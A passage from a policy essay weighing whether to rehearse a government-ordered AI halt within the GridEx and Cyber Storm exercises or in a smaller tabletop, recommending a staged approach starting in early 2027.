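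The best objection to adding a halt to GridEx or Cyber Storm is that both are already crowded, and a separate exercise could concentrate on AI. Operators would have to fit the halt into two days that already cover drones, fuel and communications. AI developers also aren't part of the electricity industry, and many utilities would have little to do while lawyers discussed an order. A small tabletop could settle the wording and the restart conditions more cheaply. It would also respond to the call for playbooks and clearly named leads in Arnold and colleagues' report on RAND's Societal Warfare games.

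It makes sense to start with a small exercise in early 2027, in which ten organizations spend half a day testing the script and correcting the injects that don't work. A large exercise would still be needed afterwards to find out how many of several hundred organizations depend on the same model. Cyber Storm is the better choice for rehearsing the halt order and its effects on customers, since CISA runs it and would issue the order under the House bill. The data center shutdown belongs in GridEx, which is next due in 2027 and already includes the reliability coordinators.
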